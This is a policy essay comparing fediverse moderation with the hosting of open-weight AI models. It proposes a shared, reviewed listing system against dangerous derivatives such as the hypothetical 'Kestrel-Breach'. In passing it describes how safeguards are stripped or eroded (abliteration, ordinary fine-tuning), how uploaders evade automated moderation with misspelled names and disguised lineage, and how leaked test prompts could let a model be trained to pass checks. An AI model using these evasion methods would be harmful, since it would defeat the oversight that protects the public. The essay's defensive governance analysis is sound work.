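Gorwa and Veale come closest to making this comparison, but they compare model hubs with online platforms in general rather than with federated networks.

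Other work defends principles that could apply to both federated networks and open-weight models. In *Decentralised content moderation*, Friedl and Morgan (2024) use the title term for arrangements that spread both the authority and the responsibility to moderate across many actors. *Responsibility follows control* argues that responsibility should follow meaningful control, and objects that debates about open-weight models often treat the developer's decision to release a model as the only one that counts. On that principle, a hub would answer for what it distributes and an inference provider for what it runs, much as each administrator answers for one server. This division is reasonable, but it doesn't guarantee that the separate efforts will together provide protection.

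*Social.Wiki* (2026) describes a decentralised system for publishing on the web and accepts that harmful content will almost always exist somewhere in it. Communities in the system decide what to endorse, flag and help others discover, so they govern how far content spreads. This approach suits posts better than models, because a post usually does less harm when few people see it.

### Six points of comparison

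| Question | Fediverse | Open-weight models | How well does the comparison hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who benefits from a refusal? | The blocking server's users | Often people who have never visited the hub | Poorly, except for malware |
| What does the host refuse? | Usually a server with a record of conduct | A file, or the account that uploaded it | Partly |
| Can anyone recall copies? | Other servers may ignore a deletion notice | Nobody can reach files on private computers | Well |
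| Can the host see misuse? | Often, because the post itself does the harm | Only if the model runs on the host's machines | Poorly for hubs, better for inference providers |
| How bad is the worst outcome? | Severe harm to individuals, including child abuse and incitement to violence | Possibly an attack on a great many people | Poorly |
| How concentrated are the hosts? | Tens of thousands of servers | One dominant hub and several smaller ones | Poorly |

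Hosts can sometimes learn about misuse from public evidence. Wang and colleagues searched GitHub for software that used the harmful image models in their study and found 1,102 projects. Only 15 were clearly designed for harmful services. One was a role-playing chatbot that combined an image model for pornography with a language model with its safeguards removed, and its characters included a 17-year-old girl. A hub that found such a project could review both models. But the search could find only projects with published code, so it could not detect private use.

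### One willing host is enough

Suppose harassers on one fediverse server target Ben, who has an account on another. Once Ben's administrator blocks the harassers' server, its posts no longer reach him there, even if every other server still accepts them. Now suppose a criminal wants a model that writes ransomware. If one hub has deleted it, the criminal can still get it from any other hub that carries it.

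To see how much this matters, imagine 20 hosts that each refuse the model with probability 0.926. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 refuse is 0.926²⁰, or about 21.5%. The chance that at least one carries the model is therefore

1 − 0.926²⁰ ≈ 78.5%.

The 0.926 is the share of monitored services that blocked the server the FBI seized. It is used here as an illustration because nobody has measured how often hubs refuse dangerous models. That rate would protect the users of 18 or 19 out of 20 fediverse servers, but it would still leave the criminal with a better than three-in-four chance of finding a host for the model.

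If each host refused 99% of the time, the chance of finding a willing one would fall to about 18%. To bring it below 5%, each host would have to refuse about 99.75% of the time.

The calculation assumes that all hosts are equally strict, that none copies another's decision, and that the criminal can search all 20 without effort. None of these assumptions is quite true. At the other extreme, if all 20 followed one shared decision with a 92.6% chance of being a refusal, the chance of finding a willing host would be only 7.4%.

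Real hubs also differ in what they refuse. Wang and colleagues compared the policies of seven hubs and found that all seven prohibited or restricted models of real people, but only four did so for models that depict cruel violence, and only one for health and medical information. An eighth site, CivArchive, the archive where the researchers found models that Civitai had removed, publishes no content policy. If one host never refuses, the chance of finding the model is 100%, whatever the other 19 do.

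But CivArchive is less independent than it looks, because it is mainly a catalogue and its instructions to contributors make Hugging Face its main storage site. If Hugging Face deleted a file, CivArchive's link to that copy would stop working, though another copy might remain because entries list an average of 1.84 sources each. The number of sites advertising a model can therefore exceed the number of hosts that would have to refuse it to make it unavailable.

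### Weakest-link goods

Economists have a name for situations in which the least careful participant determines how safe everyone is. A *public good* is something that benefits a whole group, including members who contributed nothing to it. Economists had usually assumed that the amount of a public good was the sum of what people contributed. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, examined two alternatives. If *x*₁ to *x*ₙ are the individual contributions, the total amount *X* under each rule is:

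- **Summation:** *X* = *x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*ₙ
- **Weakest link:** *X* = the smallest contribution
- **Best shot:** *X* = the largest contribution

Suppose three hubs rate their efforts to keep out dangerous models at 9, 8 and 1 out of 10. Summation gives a total of 18, but the weakest-link rule gives 1, because anyone the two strict hubs turn away can go to the lax one.

Keeping a model out of circulation is close to a weakest-link good, whereas Ben's administrator can protect him from harassers without help from other servers. But the fediverse has weakest-link problems too, such as the child abuse images on Lemmy, which remained available as long as any one server kept a copy.

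Finding a dangerous model is closer to a best-shot good. Once one researcher publishes the model file's hash, every hub can use it, and a second researcher who finds the same file adds little.

Hirshleifer showed that groups tend to underprovide weakest-link goods less than the standard theory predicts, and best-shot goods more. Members who cut their effort under the weakest-link rule may lower the total for everyone, including themselves, so they cannot leave the work to others. The best-shot rule gives everyone a reason to wait for somebody else. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested these predictions in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* and found strong support for them.

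This would be encouraging if all model hubs wanted the same thing, but CivArchive exists to preserve access to models that other hubs have removed, so it does nothing to keep them out and doesn't consider that a failure. The weakest-link rule also gives stricter hubs a reason to do less. If one hub will carry a model regardless, another can argue that deleting it would take staff time and annoy users without making anyone safer. The prediction about best-shot goods may be more relevant. It suggests that hubs will tend to leave finding dangerous models to outside researchers, as several did in the cases so far.

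### How much friction helps

Deleting a model from one hub may still limit its use while another hub carries it, because many people may not bother to look for it elsewhere. The best evidence comes from research on film piracy in Britain, where courts ordered internet providers in three waves to block piracy sites while the films stayed online.

*The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2020) compared people who had used the blocked sites heavily with people who had used them little or not at all. In 2012, the providers blocked only The Pirate Bay, the most popular site. Its users moved to other piracy sites or used VPNs, which disguise a person's location, and watched no more legal content than before. The providers blocked 19 more sites in 2013 and another 53 in 2014. Both times, piracy fell and the affected users watched more on legal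 services. *Website Blocking Revisited* (Smith) reports that piracy fell by 22% among affected users after the 2014 blocks.

Danaher and colleagues attribute the difference to the effort of searching and learning. Most users already know an alternative when one site disappears, but when dozens do, they have to find an unfamiliar site, learn to use it and risk malware. This suggests that removing a model from one hub achieves little, while removing it from most hubs could achieve a good deal even if a few refuse to take part.

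The piracy data suggest that friction can affect heavy users as well as casual ones. Smith, one of the study's authors, reports in an earlier summary with the same title that the heaviest users of the sites blocked in 2013 increased their use of paid streaming by 23.6%, compared with 3.5% for the lightest. But the heaviest users also lost the most when the sites disappeared, so they were not necessarily the most determined. Smith suspects that further blocks would bring diminishing returns because the remaining pirates are more scattered or less willing to pay. A later study of Brazil and India also found more legal viewing after blocks, but the effects on unblocked piracy sites were mixed, and nobody yet knows how long the gains last (TorrentFreak's *Pirate Site Blocking Boosts Legal Consumption, Research Finds*).

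Two differences suggest weaker effects for models. First, pirates could switch to Netflix, which offered much the same thing legally. A novelist who wants an uncensored model may settle for an ordinary one, but someone planning extortion has no legal substitute. Second, pirates had to search again whenever they wanted a new film and their usual site had gone, while a person who downloads a model has to find it only once.

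Makers of harmful models also make searching for them easier. Wang and colleagues found 2,520 links in model descriptions that sent visitors to the same model on another hub. Someone who saved such a description before the model was removed already knows where else to find it. However, the makers of 66 models disguised words in the models' names, writing "Su1cide" for example, to avoid automated moderation. This makes the models harder to find for both moderators and anyone who searches for the normal spelling.

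#### Hardware as a barrier

Large models are hard to run as well as hard to find. Even at 4 bits per parameter, GLM-5.2 takes up about 377 gigabytes, so it needs five specialised graphics cards with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Few people own such equipment, so most would have to rent machines or use an inference provider, which can refuse to run the model.

But most downloads are of much smaller models. *The ATOM Report* tracked about 1,500 prominent open language models and found that those with fewer than 10 billion parameters accounted for about 75% of downloads (Lambert and Brand, 2026). Many ordinary computers can run a compressed model of that size. Downloads understate the use of large models, though, because people often use them through a provider. On the inference service OpenRouter, DeepSeek's models had the largest share of open-model use in January 2026, at 31%.

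Inference providers could therefore restrict the use of the largest open models, which tend to be the most capable, more effectively than hubs can restrict small ones. The advantage is temporary for any given level of ability, because developers keep improving smaller models and other people compress the large ones. A company that rents out machines may also not know which models its customers run on them. Some providers have little interest in refusing harmful models, and thousands of harmful image models are on sale through two of them.

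#### When one success is too many

Friction works best against harms that add up from many small acts. If refusals stop a fifth of the people who would have made sexual images of their classmates, roughly a fifth of the victims may be spared. Friction works less well against an attack so destructive that a single success would be a disaster.

Suppose 100 people want to use a model for such an attack and each has a 1% chance of succeeding. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If refusals lead 80 of them to give up, the chance falls to 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%.

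But the people who give up are probably the least capable. Suppose instead that the 20 who persist each have a 4% chance of success and the other 80 each have 0.25%. The expected number of successes before anyone gives up is still one, but the chance of at least one success now falls only from about 64% to 56% when the 80 give up. These numbers are invented, and no one knows the real ones. The example shows that friction's value against the worst attacks depends less on how many people it stops than on whether it stops the capable ones.

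### Recognising a bad server and a bad model

Fediverse administrators usually judge a server by what its users post and how its operator responds to complaints. Pawoo.net, a large Japanese server, hosted anime images that sexualised minors. The material was legal in Japan, but many administrators elsewhere objected to it and defederated from the server (*Navigating Decentralized Online Social Networks* (2025)). Because administrators could see the images, they could agree on what Pawoo hosted even though their countries' laws differed.

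A server's domain also links it to its past behaviour. An operator can move to a new domain, as trolls do, but an established server would lose its connections and its members would have to rebuild theirs. A renamed derivative model works exactly as before, and a new account has no history for a hub to check. Hubs can look at the behaviour of established accounts, which helps against prolific uploaders but not against someone who uploads a single file.

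Testing a derivative model shows how it behaves, but not why. Ordinary further training can weaken safeguards unintentionally. In *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*, Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) trained LoRA adapters for six small chat models from Google, Meta and Microsoft, using Dolly, a collection of 15,000 examples of ordinary tasks such as summarising text. They then gave each model 2,400 prompts, many chosen to provoke abuse, and counted the hateful responses with an automated classifier.

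| Model | Hateful responses before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 1.1% | 8.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.6% | 6.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.1% | 7.3% |
| Phi-3-mini | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 3.9% | 6.4% |
| Llama-2-7B | 6.3% | 5.8% |

Five of the six models became clearly more likely to produce hateful text, although Dolly does not deliberately include any. The change for Llama-2-7B was too small to distinguish from chance.

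The researchers also tested popular derivatives that other people had uploaded to Hugging Face, and the labels poorly predicted the results. An "abliterated" version of Gemma-2-2B produced hateful text in 0.8% of cases, barely more than the original. A version of Phi-3-mini whose name did not suggest weaker safeguards reached 10.0%, almost three times the original's rate. None of the uploaders had published safety test results. Hateful text is only one kind of harm, however, and a model without refusals could help with a cyberattack without producing any.

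More recent work finds the same problem but a less consistent pattern. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) treats the loss of safeguards as the expected result of standard training on harmless material, such as film reviews, school mathematics problems and news articles. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) tested public derivatives of two small models for compliance with harmful requests, help with cyberattacks, refusal of harmless requests and general ability. The Llama derivatives' average safety score was 4.9 points below that of Meta's chat model.

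That average covers eight models, including Llama's original base model, which never had the chat model's safety training. Without the base model, the average loss falls to about 3.1 points, and much of that comes from a single derivative that lost 14.2 points. Another derivative became 6.2 points safer. An abliterated model lost only 1.9 points, less than a model trained to write code. Derivatives in the Qwen group showed no average loss of safety, but they refused more harmless requests. Han and Takahashi chose well-documented models and deliberately included some unsafe ones, so their averages do not describe Hugging Face as a whole.

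Teaching a model German or customer service can weaken its refusals, so a hub that treated every loss of refusals as a sign of bad intent would accuse innocent people. A fediverse administrator who gets a complaint can write to the other server's operator and watch what happens next. A hub can also ask an uploader to explain a result, and many uploaders would probably welcome the warning. But a malicious uploader can claim to have weakened the safeguards by accident, and the file may not show whether that is true.

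Accidental losses of safety are easier to repair. Han and Takahashi extracted a direction associated with safe behaviour from the original model and added it to the derivatives as a small adapter, which is roughly the reverse of abliteration. The adapter raised the Llama group's average safety score by about 8.5 points, more than the derivatives had lost. A company that wants a safe chatbot can attach the adapter without further training, but it does not stop criminals, who can leave it off.

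### Fewer hosts, larger mistakes

Model distribution is much more centralised than the fediverse. Choksi, Mandel and Benthall (2025) call Hugging Face "the definitive hub" for open AI in *The Brief and Wondrous Life of Open Models*, and Lambert and Brand call it the primary destination for open models. Mastodon's developers had to persuade hundreds of administrators, most of them volunteers, to isolate Gab. By contrast, a handful of companies with paid staff could remove a model from most of the places where people look for it.

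The concentration of model hosting on Hugging Face also makes moderation errors more serious. If one fediverse server wrongly blocks another, the blocking server's users can move to one that doesn't, and the blocked server can still exchange posts with thousands of others. If Hugging Face wrongly deletes a model, its maker can upload it elsewhere but loses most of its potential users.

Copying decisions makes this worse. Suppose each of 20 hosts has a 5% chance of mistakenly refusing a harmless model. The chance that all 20 refuse it is practically zero if they decide separately, but 5% if they all follow one shared decision. In the earlier example, coordination reduced the criminal's chance of finding a willing host from 78.5% to 7.4%. It would similarly reduce a legitimate researcher's chance of finding a host after a mistaken refusal.

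Mistaken refusals also hindered Hugging Face in July 2026, when commercial models would not analyse evidence of a break-in at the company. OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs* concludes that a defender who relies on someone else's model also needs the provider's permission.

Centralisation may also not last. Noema Atlas, a new network that passes model weights directly between users' computers, is a response to the community's reliance on Hugging Face and to the fear that a government might restrict access to Chinese models (AI-Radar). It has no central staff who could delete a file. It is probably less convenient than a hub, so most people have little reason to switch as long as Hugging Face carries what they want. If hubs removed many lawful models, ordinary users would have a reason to switch, and the hubs would lose influence over the dangerous models too.

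### Which harms fit the comparison

Lessons from the fediverse apply best when the people harmed are the host's own users, and least when one person with a single copy of a model can harm many outsiders.

| Rank | Harm | Main victims | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Malware in model files | People who download them | Close |
| 2 | Accidental loss of safeguards | Businesses that use the model, and their customers | Fairly close |
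| 3 | Sexual images of real people | The people shown | Partial |
| 4 | Fraud and extortion by unskilled attackers | People and businesses unconnected to the hub | Weak |
| 5 | A mass attack by a capable group | The public | Very poor |

Malware comes first because a hub that warns its visitors protects them whatever other hubs do, just as Ben's administrator protects Ben. Warnings also help when a model has accidentally lost its safeguards, since most people who use it would want to know. This case ranks slightly lower because a faulty chatbot's customers didn't choose the model and may never see the hub's warning.

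Sexual images fall in the middle. The woman in the picture gains little from one hub's refusal to host a model if her harasser can get it from another, and the re-uploads after Civitai's ban show how easily copies survive. But many of the people who make these images want a quick, easy tool, so making the models harder to get should prevent some of the harm. Many also use hosted apps, where refusing individual requests is closer to moderating a server than to deleting a file.

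The harm from fraud and extortion also accumulates over many separate acts, so widespread refusals could reduce it. These crimes rank lower because the prospect of money gives criminals more reason to keep looking after a refusal, and because criminals can use a downloaded model against new victims for years.

The comparison is weakest for mass attacks. A capable group planning one needs only a single copy of the model, has the patience to search for it and may be able to remove the safeguards itself. Even if 99 out of 100 hosts refused to carry the model, the group could get it from the remaining one. If a model could make such an attack much easier, the most important decision is whether to publish the weights at all, and only the developer can make that decision.

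## How model hosts could coordinate against a dangerous derivative

Suppose a company publishes Kestrel, an open-weight model with 100 billion parameters that is unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws. A month later, someone uploads a derivative called Kestrel-Breach to a large hub, promising that it never refuses and recommending it for ransomware. No group of hubs has agreed on a procedure for dealing with such a model, but most of the parts of one already exist, some on the fediverse and some in the systems that companies use against terrorist material and child abuse images.

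No list can take Kestrel-Breach out of circulation, because a single willing host can keep it available and people can pass copies directly between their own computers. A shared procedure could still make the model much harder to find and spare each host from repeating the same investigation.

### The first three days

Suppose a security researcher notices the page for Kestrel-Breach, a dangerous derivative, and wants to warn the hub. A fediverse user might post a warning about a server under #FediBlock, where any administrator can read it and block the server. But a public warning about Kestrel-Breach would also reach people who want the model, and they could download it before the hub's staff acted. Hugging Face opens a public discussion for each report, which creates the same risk.

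The researcher should therefore report the model privately. SW-ISAC, the alert service for fediverse administrators, is a good example to follow because it marks each alert to limit who may pass it on. However, its membership is by invitation only, so a small hub with no contacts would not receive the alerts. Any host that meets published conditions should be able to join, and anyone should be able to send a report.

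The hub should next pause downloads, for perhaps three days, and ask the uploader for an explanation during the pause. This reverses fediverse practice, where IFTAS gives the administrator of a neglected server at least two weeks to respond before listing it. If people download Kestrel-Breach 500 times a day, a two-week wait would allow 7,000 downloads that nobody can recall. Unlike a mistaken defederation, which permanently breaks follow relationships, a mistaken pause only delays legitimate users by three days. Downloads should resume automatically unless reviewers find a reason to extend the pause, so that hubs can't use pauses as unannounced bans.

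Two reviewers from different organisations then examine the model, and neither sees the other's conclusion until both have finished. This step borrows human review from IFTAS rather than CARIAD's 51% rule, which would not work here because one hub dominates and there are too few others for a majority vote to be meaningful. Keeping the reviewers apart also prevents copying, which can make one administrator's decision look like seven independent ones.

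### Identifying the model and its copies

The reviewers have to establish what Kestrel-Breach is, and every other host has to recognise copies of it. They can compare file hashes, compare parameters or test how a model behaves.

Hosts should check file hashes first because doing so takes very little work. At 16 bits per parameter, Kestrel-Breach is 200 gigabytes, which an uploader might split into 40 files of 5 gigabytes, each with its own hash. If someone changes a single parameter and uploads the model again, one hash changes and the other 39 still match. The reviewers must leave any file that is identical to one in the original Kestrel off the list, or hosts would flag Kestrel too. Compressing the model changes every file, so a compressed copy would match none of the 40 hashes.

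Comparing two models' parameters can reveal that one was derived from the other, even if the uploader hides it. Models trained separately end up with unrelated parameters, while a derivative's parameters usually stay close to its parent's. If three of Kestrel's parameters are 0.52, −1.10 and 0.31, the same three in a derivative might be 0.53, −1.08 and 0.31. Compressing the derivative rounds its parameters, but they still resemble Kestrel's.

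Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) review methods for detecting whether models are related in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. Checking two models takes little computation, but mapping the relationships across a whole hub with current methods would take millions of comparisons, and thousands of new models may arrive every day. The methods also work poorly on merged models, models trained on another model's output, and models whose origins have been deliberately disguised. They can produce false matches and miss real ones.

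Even a perfect comparison would show only that a model belongs to the Kestrel family, and most models in that family would be harmless. It may not identify the specific model, because removing refusals can take a very small edit, and heavy compression may change the parameters more than that edit did.

A behavioural test measures the danger directly. The reviewers could give Kestrel and Kestrel-Breach the same 200 requests for help with attacks and count the refusals, then have both models attack a practice network to see how much each could help an unskilled attacker. This test works on a model of any origin, but it requires running a very large model and can miss abilities that the reviewers' prompts don't bring out. Casper and colleagues report that there is no standard procedure yet for testing open-weight models under tampering.

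| Method | What it detects | What it misses | Cost | Main source of false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File hash | Exact copies under any name | Files with any change | Almost nothing | Mistakes in the list |
| Parameter comparison | Many further-trained or compressed relatives | Many merged, imitated or disguised models | Low for one pair, very high for a whole hub | Harmless relatives |
| Behavioural test | Dangerous behaviour, whatever the model's origin | Abilities that the test does not bring out | High for large models | Models that lost their refusals by accident |

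False positives matter more when dangerous models are rare. Suppose a hub runs an automatic test on 10,000 derivatives of highly capable models, 20 of which are dangerous. If the test detects 95% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 2% of the rest, it would flag 19 dangerous models and about 200 harmless ones. More than nine in ten flagged models would be harmless, so a hub should review a flagged model before listing it as dangerous.

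The three methods work best in sequence. A hub can check the hash of every upload, compare parameters only when an upload has the same structure as a known dangerous model, and run behavioural tests on the few uploads that closely resemble that model.

Hosts could share tests as well as verdicts. *Collaborative Content Moderation in the Fediverse* (Bin Zia, Castro and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which servers with similar needs exchange parts of the moderation models they have trained. On data from 50 Mastodon servers, this raised the average score for detecting harmful posts from 0.63 to 0.71, where 1 is perfect. The researchers used the Perspective tool's ratings as the correct answers, so the score measures agreement with Perspective rather than with real administrators. Hosts that shared tests could check a listing for themselves, though an uploader who obtained the test questions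 could train a model to pass.

### What an entry would contain

Fediverse moderators asked for blocklists that include evidence, dates and whether an administrator had copied a block from someone else. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that compiles hashes of child abuse images, already records much of this. According to IWF's *All-time hash data*, a person views each image, grades its severity and adds descriptive data, and a separate team checks the grades.

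An entry for Kestrel-Breach could look like this:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| File hashes | 38 hashes, leaving out two files identical to Kestrel's |
| Lineage | Derived from Kestrel, confirmed by parameter comparison; the uploader named no parent |
| Category of harm | Cyberattacks |
| Evidence | Refused 4 of 200 attack requests (Kestrel refused 160); completed 18 of 40 practice attacks from one plain instruction (Kestrel completed 3); saved copy of the model's page |
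| Severity | 3 of 3 |
| Dates | Reported 1 March, listed 4 March, expires 4 September unless renewed |
| Reviewers | One hub's safety team and one outside laboratory, working separately |
| Appeal | Contact address, reply within five working days, decision by people who took no part in the listing |

The severity grade should depend on how much the derivative adds to what an unskilled attacker could already do. The ransomware advertisement is a good reason to examine Kestrel-Breach before other models, but it shouldn't determine the grade. If the original Kestrel had completed 17 of the 40 practice attacks, the derivative would add little and deserve a low grade, and the problem would lie with Kestrel.

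Entries need an expiry date because models become outdated. If much better hacking models are freely available by September, keeping Kestrel-Breach on the list achieves nothing and still takes up reviewers' time. Model hosts should receive corrections and expiries automatically, as administrators did through FediCheck.

### What each host could do

Model hosts need a graded range of measures, like the one Mastodon gives administrators, but the right measure depends on what a host controls.

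| Severity | Hubs | Inference providers | Makers of local software |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Weakened safeguards, little added danger | Show the test results on the model's page | Tell customers and offer a filter | Show a warning |
| 2. Substantial help to attackers, with clear uses for defenders | Require manual approval and hide the model from search | Serve only customers they have vetted | Leave the model out of built-in libraries |
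| 3. Lets an unskilled person carry out a damaging attack | Delete the model and block matching uploads | Refuse to run it and review past use | Refuse to download it |

Manual approval at the second level keeps the model available to security teams. A hub that deletes a model at the third level could still give vetted researchers a copy.

An inference provider that had been running Kestrel-Breach could check whether a customer had used it in an attack and warn the victim.

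Makers of software for running models at home are in much the same position as the app developers who blocked Gab. Programs such as Ollama include a library of models, and their makers can remove Kestrel-Breach from it or stop the program from fetching it elsewhere. A user can get around this by downloading the file in a browser, and anyone can delete the check from open-source software. The makers should not search people's computers for listed files, because that would expose what everyone runs and drive the people it targets to other programs.

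### Who should run the list

The closest precedent is the hash database of the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), a group founded by technology companies. When a member company finds terrorist material, it can add a fingerprint of the image, video or document to the database, and other members can check their users' uploads against it. GIFCT (2025) reports that the database held about 2.3 million fingerprints of roughly 408,000 distinct items at the end of 2024. There are probably more fingerprints than items because each altered version of a video needs its own fingerprint.

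Each company decides under its own rules how to respond to a match, just as an administrator can edit a blocklist before applying it, so nothing is removed automatically. GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2025* (2026) lists GitHub and Anthropic among seven new members. The group now includes a major code host and an AI developer, but its database still covers only media files, not models.

#### The "content cartel" objection

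The legal scholar Evelyn Douek criticised GIFCT and similar schemes in *The Rise of Content Cartels*. Douek (2020) defines a content cartel as an arrangement in which platforms work together to remove material or people without adequate oversight, and describes four costs:

- It becomes harder to find out who made a decision and to challenge it.
- Joint action makes a decision look more legitimate than it is.
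- Large companies set the standard for small ones.
- Identical decisions across many sites suggest that each site reached them independently.

Douek gives an example of how far one mistake can spread. In 2008 the IWF added a Scorpions album cover to its list of child abuse images. Internet providers that used the list blocked the band's Wikipedia page, and most people in Britain could not edit Wikipedia at all. This happened with child abuse images, the category where people agree most about what is illegal. Hosts disagree far more about models without safeguards, so mistakes and disputes would be more common.

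GIFCT's history also supports the warning that such schemes expand. Its database began with material from groups on a United Nations sanctions list. It added attackers' own footage in 2019, and later manifestos and branded propaganda. By the end of 2024, roughly seven in ten fingerprints were labelled "glorification of terrorist acts", a category that Douek calls notoriously vague. Some of the expansion was reasonable, since videos of massacres spread widely whether or not the killer belonged to a listed group. A list of ransomware models could expand in the same way to include models that write erotica or political satire.

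#### Replies to the objection

Douek does not oppose cooperation. One of her examples is JustPaste.it, a text-sharing site that one man ran in Poland and that supporters of Islamic State used for propaganda. He had trouble moderating Arabic and could have removed everything in the language, but joining GIFCT gave him a less drastic option. A small hub that cannot afford to test a 100-billion-parameter model has a similar choice between banning every uncensored model and hosting them all. Shared evidence would let it act on only the few models found to be dangerous.

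GIFCT has also changed since 2020. It publishes its criteria, labels its fingerprints and lets members record whether they agree with an entry. A working group reviewed the database in 2024, and GIFCT's *Hash-Sharing Database Review* describes recommendations to make it more transparent and accurate. GIFCT's *Governance* describes an advisory committee that includes governments and has a civil society majority. In autumn 2026 GIFCT announced a change in how it works with outside groups, and a new Independent Advisory Council followed.

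These changes meet only part of the criticism. A board made up of Meta, Microsoft, YouTube and up to two elected members governs GIFCT, and the council only advises. Members had recorded a second opinion on only about 2% of fingerprints. GIFCT lists several reasons why a company might withdraw a fingerprint, but an appeal by the person who posted the material is not among them. Douek had asked for a central appeal whose result would reach every platform that relied on the decision.

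#### An independent organisation

Hugging Face has the most staff and data for reviewing derivatives, but if Nvidia completes its purchase of the company, Hugging Face would be judging models made by its owner's rivals. A group of AI developers would have a similar conflict of interest, especially if American companies were reviewing derivatives of Chinese models. A government agency could obtain intelligence that nobody else has, but it could also press hosts to remove models for political reasons.

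An independent non-profit organisation is the best of these options. Hosts would commit several years in advance to paying fees based on their size, to avoid the funding failure that forced IFTAS to close most of its services. Hosts, researchers and civil society groups could share control of the board, with none holding a majority. The organisation's charter would name the categories of harm, and adding a category would require public consultation.

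Outside auditors should be able to inspect every entry. The organisation should publish how many listings it reversed and how long appeals took, because publishing a count of new entries would reward reviewers for listing more models. When a host removes a model because of the list, it should say so in its notice, to address Douek's worry about false impressions of agreement.

Each host should also make its own final decision. Competing companies that jointly refuse to carry a product may violate competition law. TechFreedom's *The First Amendment's Boundary Between Expression and Commerce* introduces essays on how that law should apply to joint moderation decisions. Sharing evidence but deciding separately probably reduces the legal risk. It also prevents a mistaken entry from removing a model from every hub at once.

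Many small hubs will apply the list unchanged. Douek made the same point about GIFCT, whose smaller members seldom have time to check matches. The quality of the review and the speed of appeals therefore matter more than a host's formal right to disagree.

### Whether a list would advertise the models

Most fediverse blocklists are public, and anyone can use one to look for the worst servers. A public list of dangerous models would help attackers more than a server blocklist does, because they could treat a severity grade of 3 as a recommendation from experts who had tested the model.

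Only GIFCT's member companies can access the fingerprints it shares, which are very hard to turn back into the original material. Hashes of model files are easier to trace to the files, because some hubs and archives display them. Someone looking for Kestrel-Breach could search for its hashes, as a journalist did for Civitai's deleted models.

How much a list would reveal depends on the model. Kestrel-Breach's purpose is already advertised, so listing it would add little beyond a quality rating. Listing an equally capable model named "Test model" would reveal more, because few people would otherwise know what it does.

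Complete secrecy would recreate the cartel that Douek described. As a compromise, the organisation could immediately give full entries to member hosts and auditors, and always notify the uploader. The public would immediately see the category, date and reasons for each listing, but not the model's name or hashes. The organisation could publish the name once most hosts had acted, unless the auditors agreed that naming the model would still help attackers. Some members will leak entries, so the test results should leave out the prompts and methods that worked best.

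### Lineage disclosure and licences

Hosts could recognise derivatives more easily if uploaders disclosed where their models came from. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) propose this in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*. They examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026:

| What the researchers looked for | Models | Share |
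|---|---|---|
| A model card | 498 | 99.6% |
| Safety-specific information | 376 | 75.2% |
| An explicit licence | 425 | 85.0% |
| An acceptable use policy | 106 | 21.2% |

The second figure is probably too high. The researchers identified safety information by keyword, and their list for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers included every word beginning with "capabilit", so a model card that mentioned coding capabilities would have counted. Downloads did not predict how much safety documentation a model had, so popularity alone does not lead developers to write more.

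Chae and colleagues propose a "safety card" with fields for the base model, any merging, and other models whose output went into the training data. It would also record which safety tests the developer ran and how the model failed them. Anyone who alters the model would have to update or replace the card.

A malicious uploader can lie on the model card, but the hub can check a named parent with one parameter comparison instead of searching the whole site. A blank parent field on a file with the same structure as Kestrel would also justify a check. Hubs could first require the field only for derivatives of a few highly capable models, which would spare most hobbyists the extra work.

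Licences are a weaker tool. Chae and colleagues found that 61.4% of the 500 models had permissive licences, such as Apache 2.0 and MIT, which let people use a model for any purpose. Alibaba publishes a usage policy for Qwen, but most Qwen models carry the Apache licence and their cards do not mention the policy. If Kestrel's developer had released Kestrel in the same way, it would have no clear ground under the licence to object to Kestrel-Breach.

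The researchers suggest a modified Apache licence with a use policy attached. Criminals would ignore it, and courts may decide that copyright doesn't protect model parameters, which would weaken any licence based on copyright. The licence would mainly help by giving developers grounds for a complaint that a hub could act on quickly. A hub could also act without the licence, because uploaders accept the hub's own rules. Chae and colleagues accept that legal enforcement is difficult and propose that hubs remove, delist or restrict models repeatedly linked to documented misuse.

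### What the law requires

Most current laws would not determine whether a hub may host Kestrel-Breach. The EU's Digital Services Act, for example, does not define which models are illegal, but it requires hosting services to let people report illegal material and to give uploaders reasons for restricting what they posted. Larger platforms must also handle complaints. A hub that removed the model because of a shared list would therefore still have to explain the removal to a European uploader, which is another reason to include evidence in each list entry.

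The EU AI Act mainly concerns developers. Chae and colleagues explain that developers who release models under free and open-source licences do not have to document them for the companies that build on them, unless the models pose a "systemic risk". The law presumes such a risk if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

People who alter a model take on a developer's duties only if the change is significant. The European Commission's guidelines suggest a threshold of one third of the computation used to train the original. If Kestrel took 10²⁵ calculations, the threshold would be about 3.3 × 10²⁴. By the usual estimate of six calculations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word), further training on a million tokens would take

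6 × 10¹¹ × 10⁶ = 6 × 10¹⁷ calculations, 

less than a five-millionth of the threshold.

Gomes (2026) points out in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that the most dangerous modifications, those that remove safeguards, therefore escape the rules for modifiers.

Laws on sexual images are more specific. The American Take It Down Act requires platforms to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, and to make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The act covers pictures and videos, so a hub might have to delete a sexual preview image while the adapter that made it stayed online. Britain's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in 2025, set out an offence of making, possessing or supplying an AI model designed to produce images of child sexual abuse. Hosts should handle such models outside the graded system, by removing them and contacting the police.

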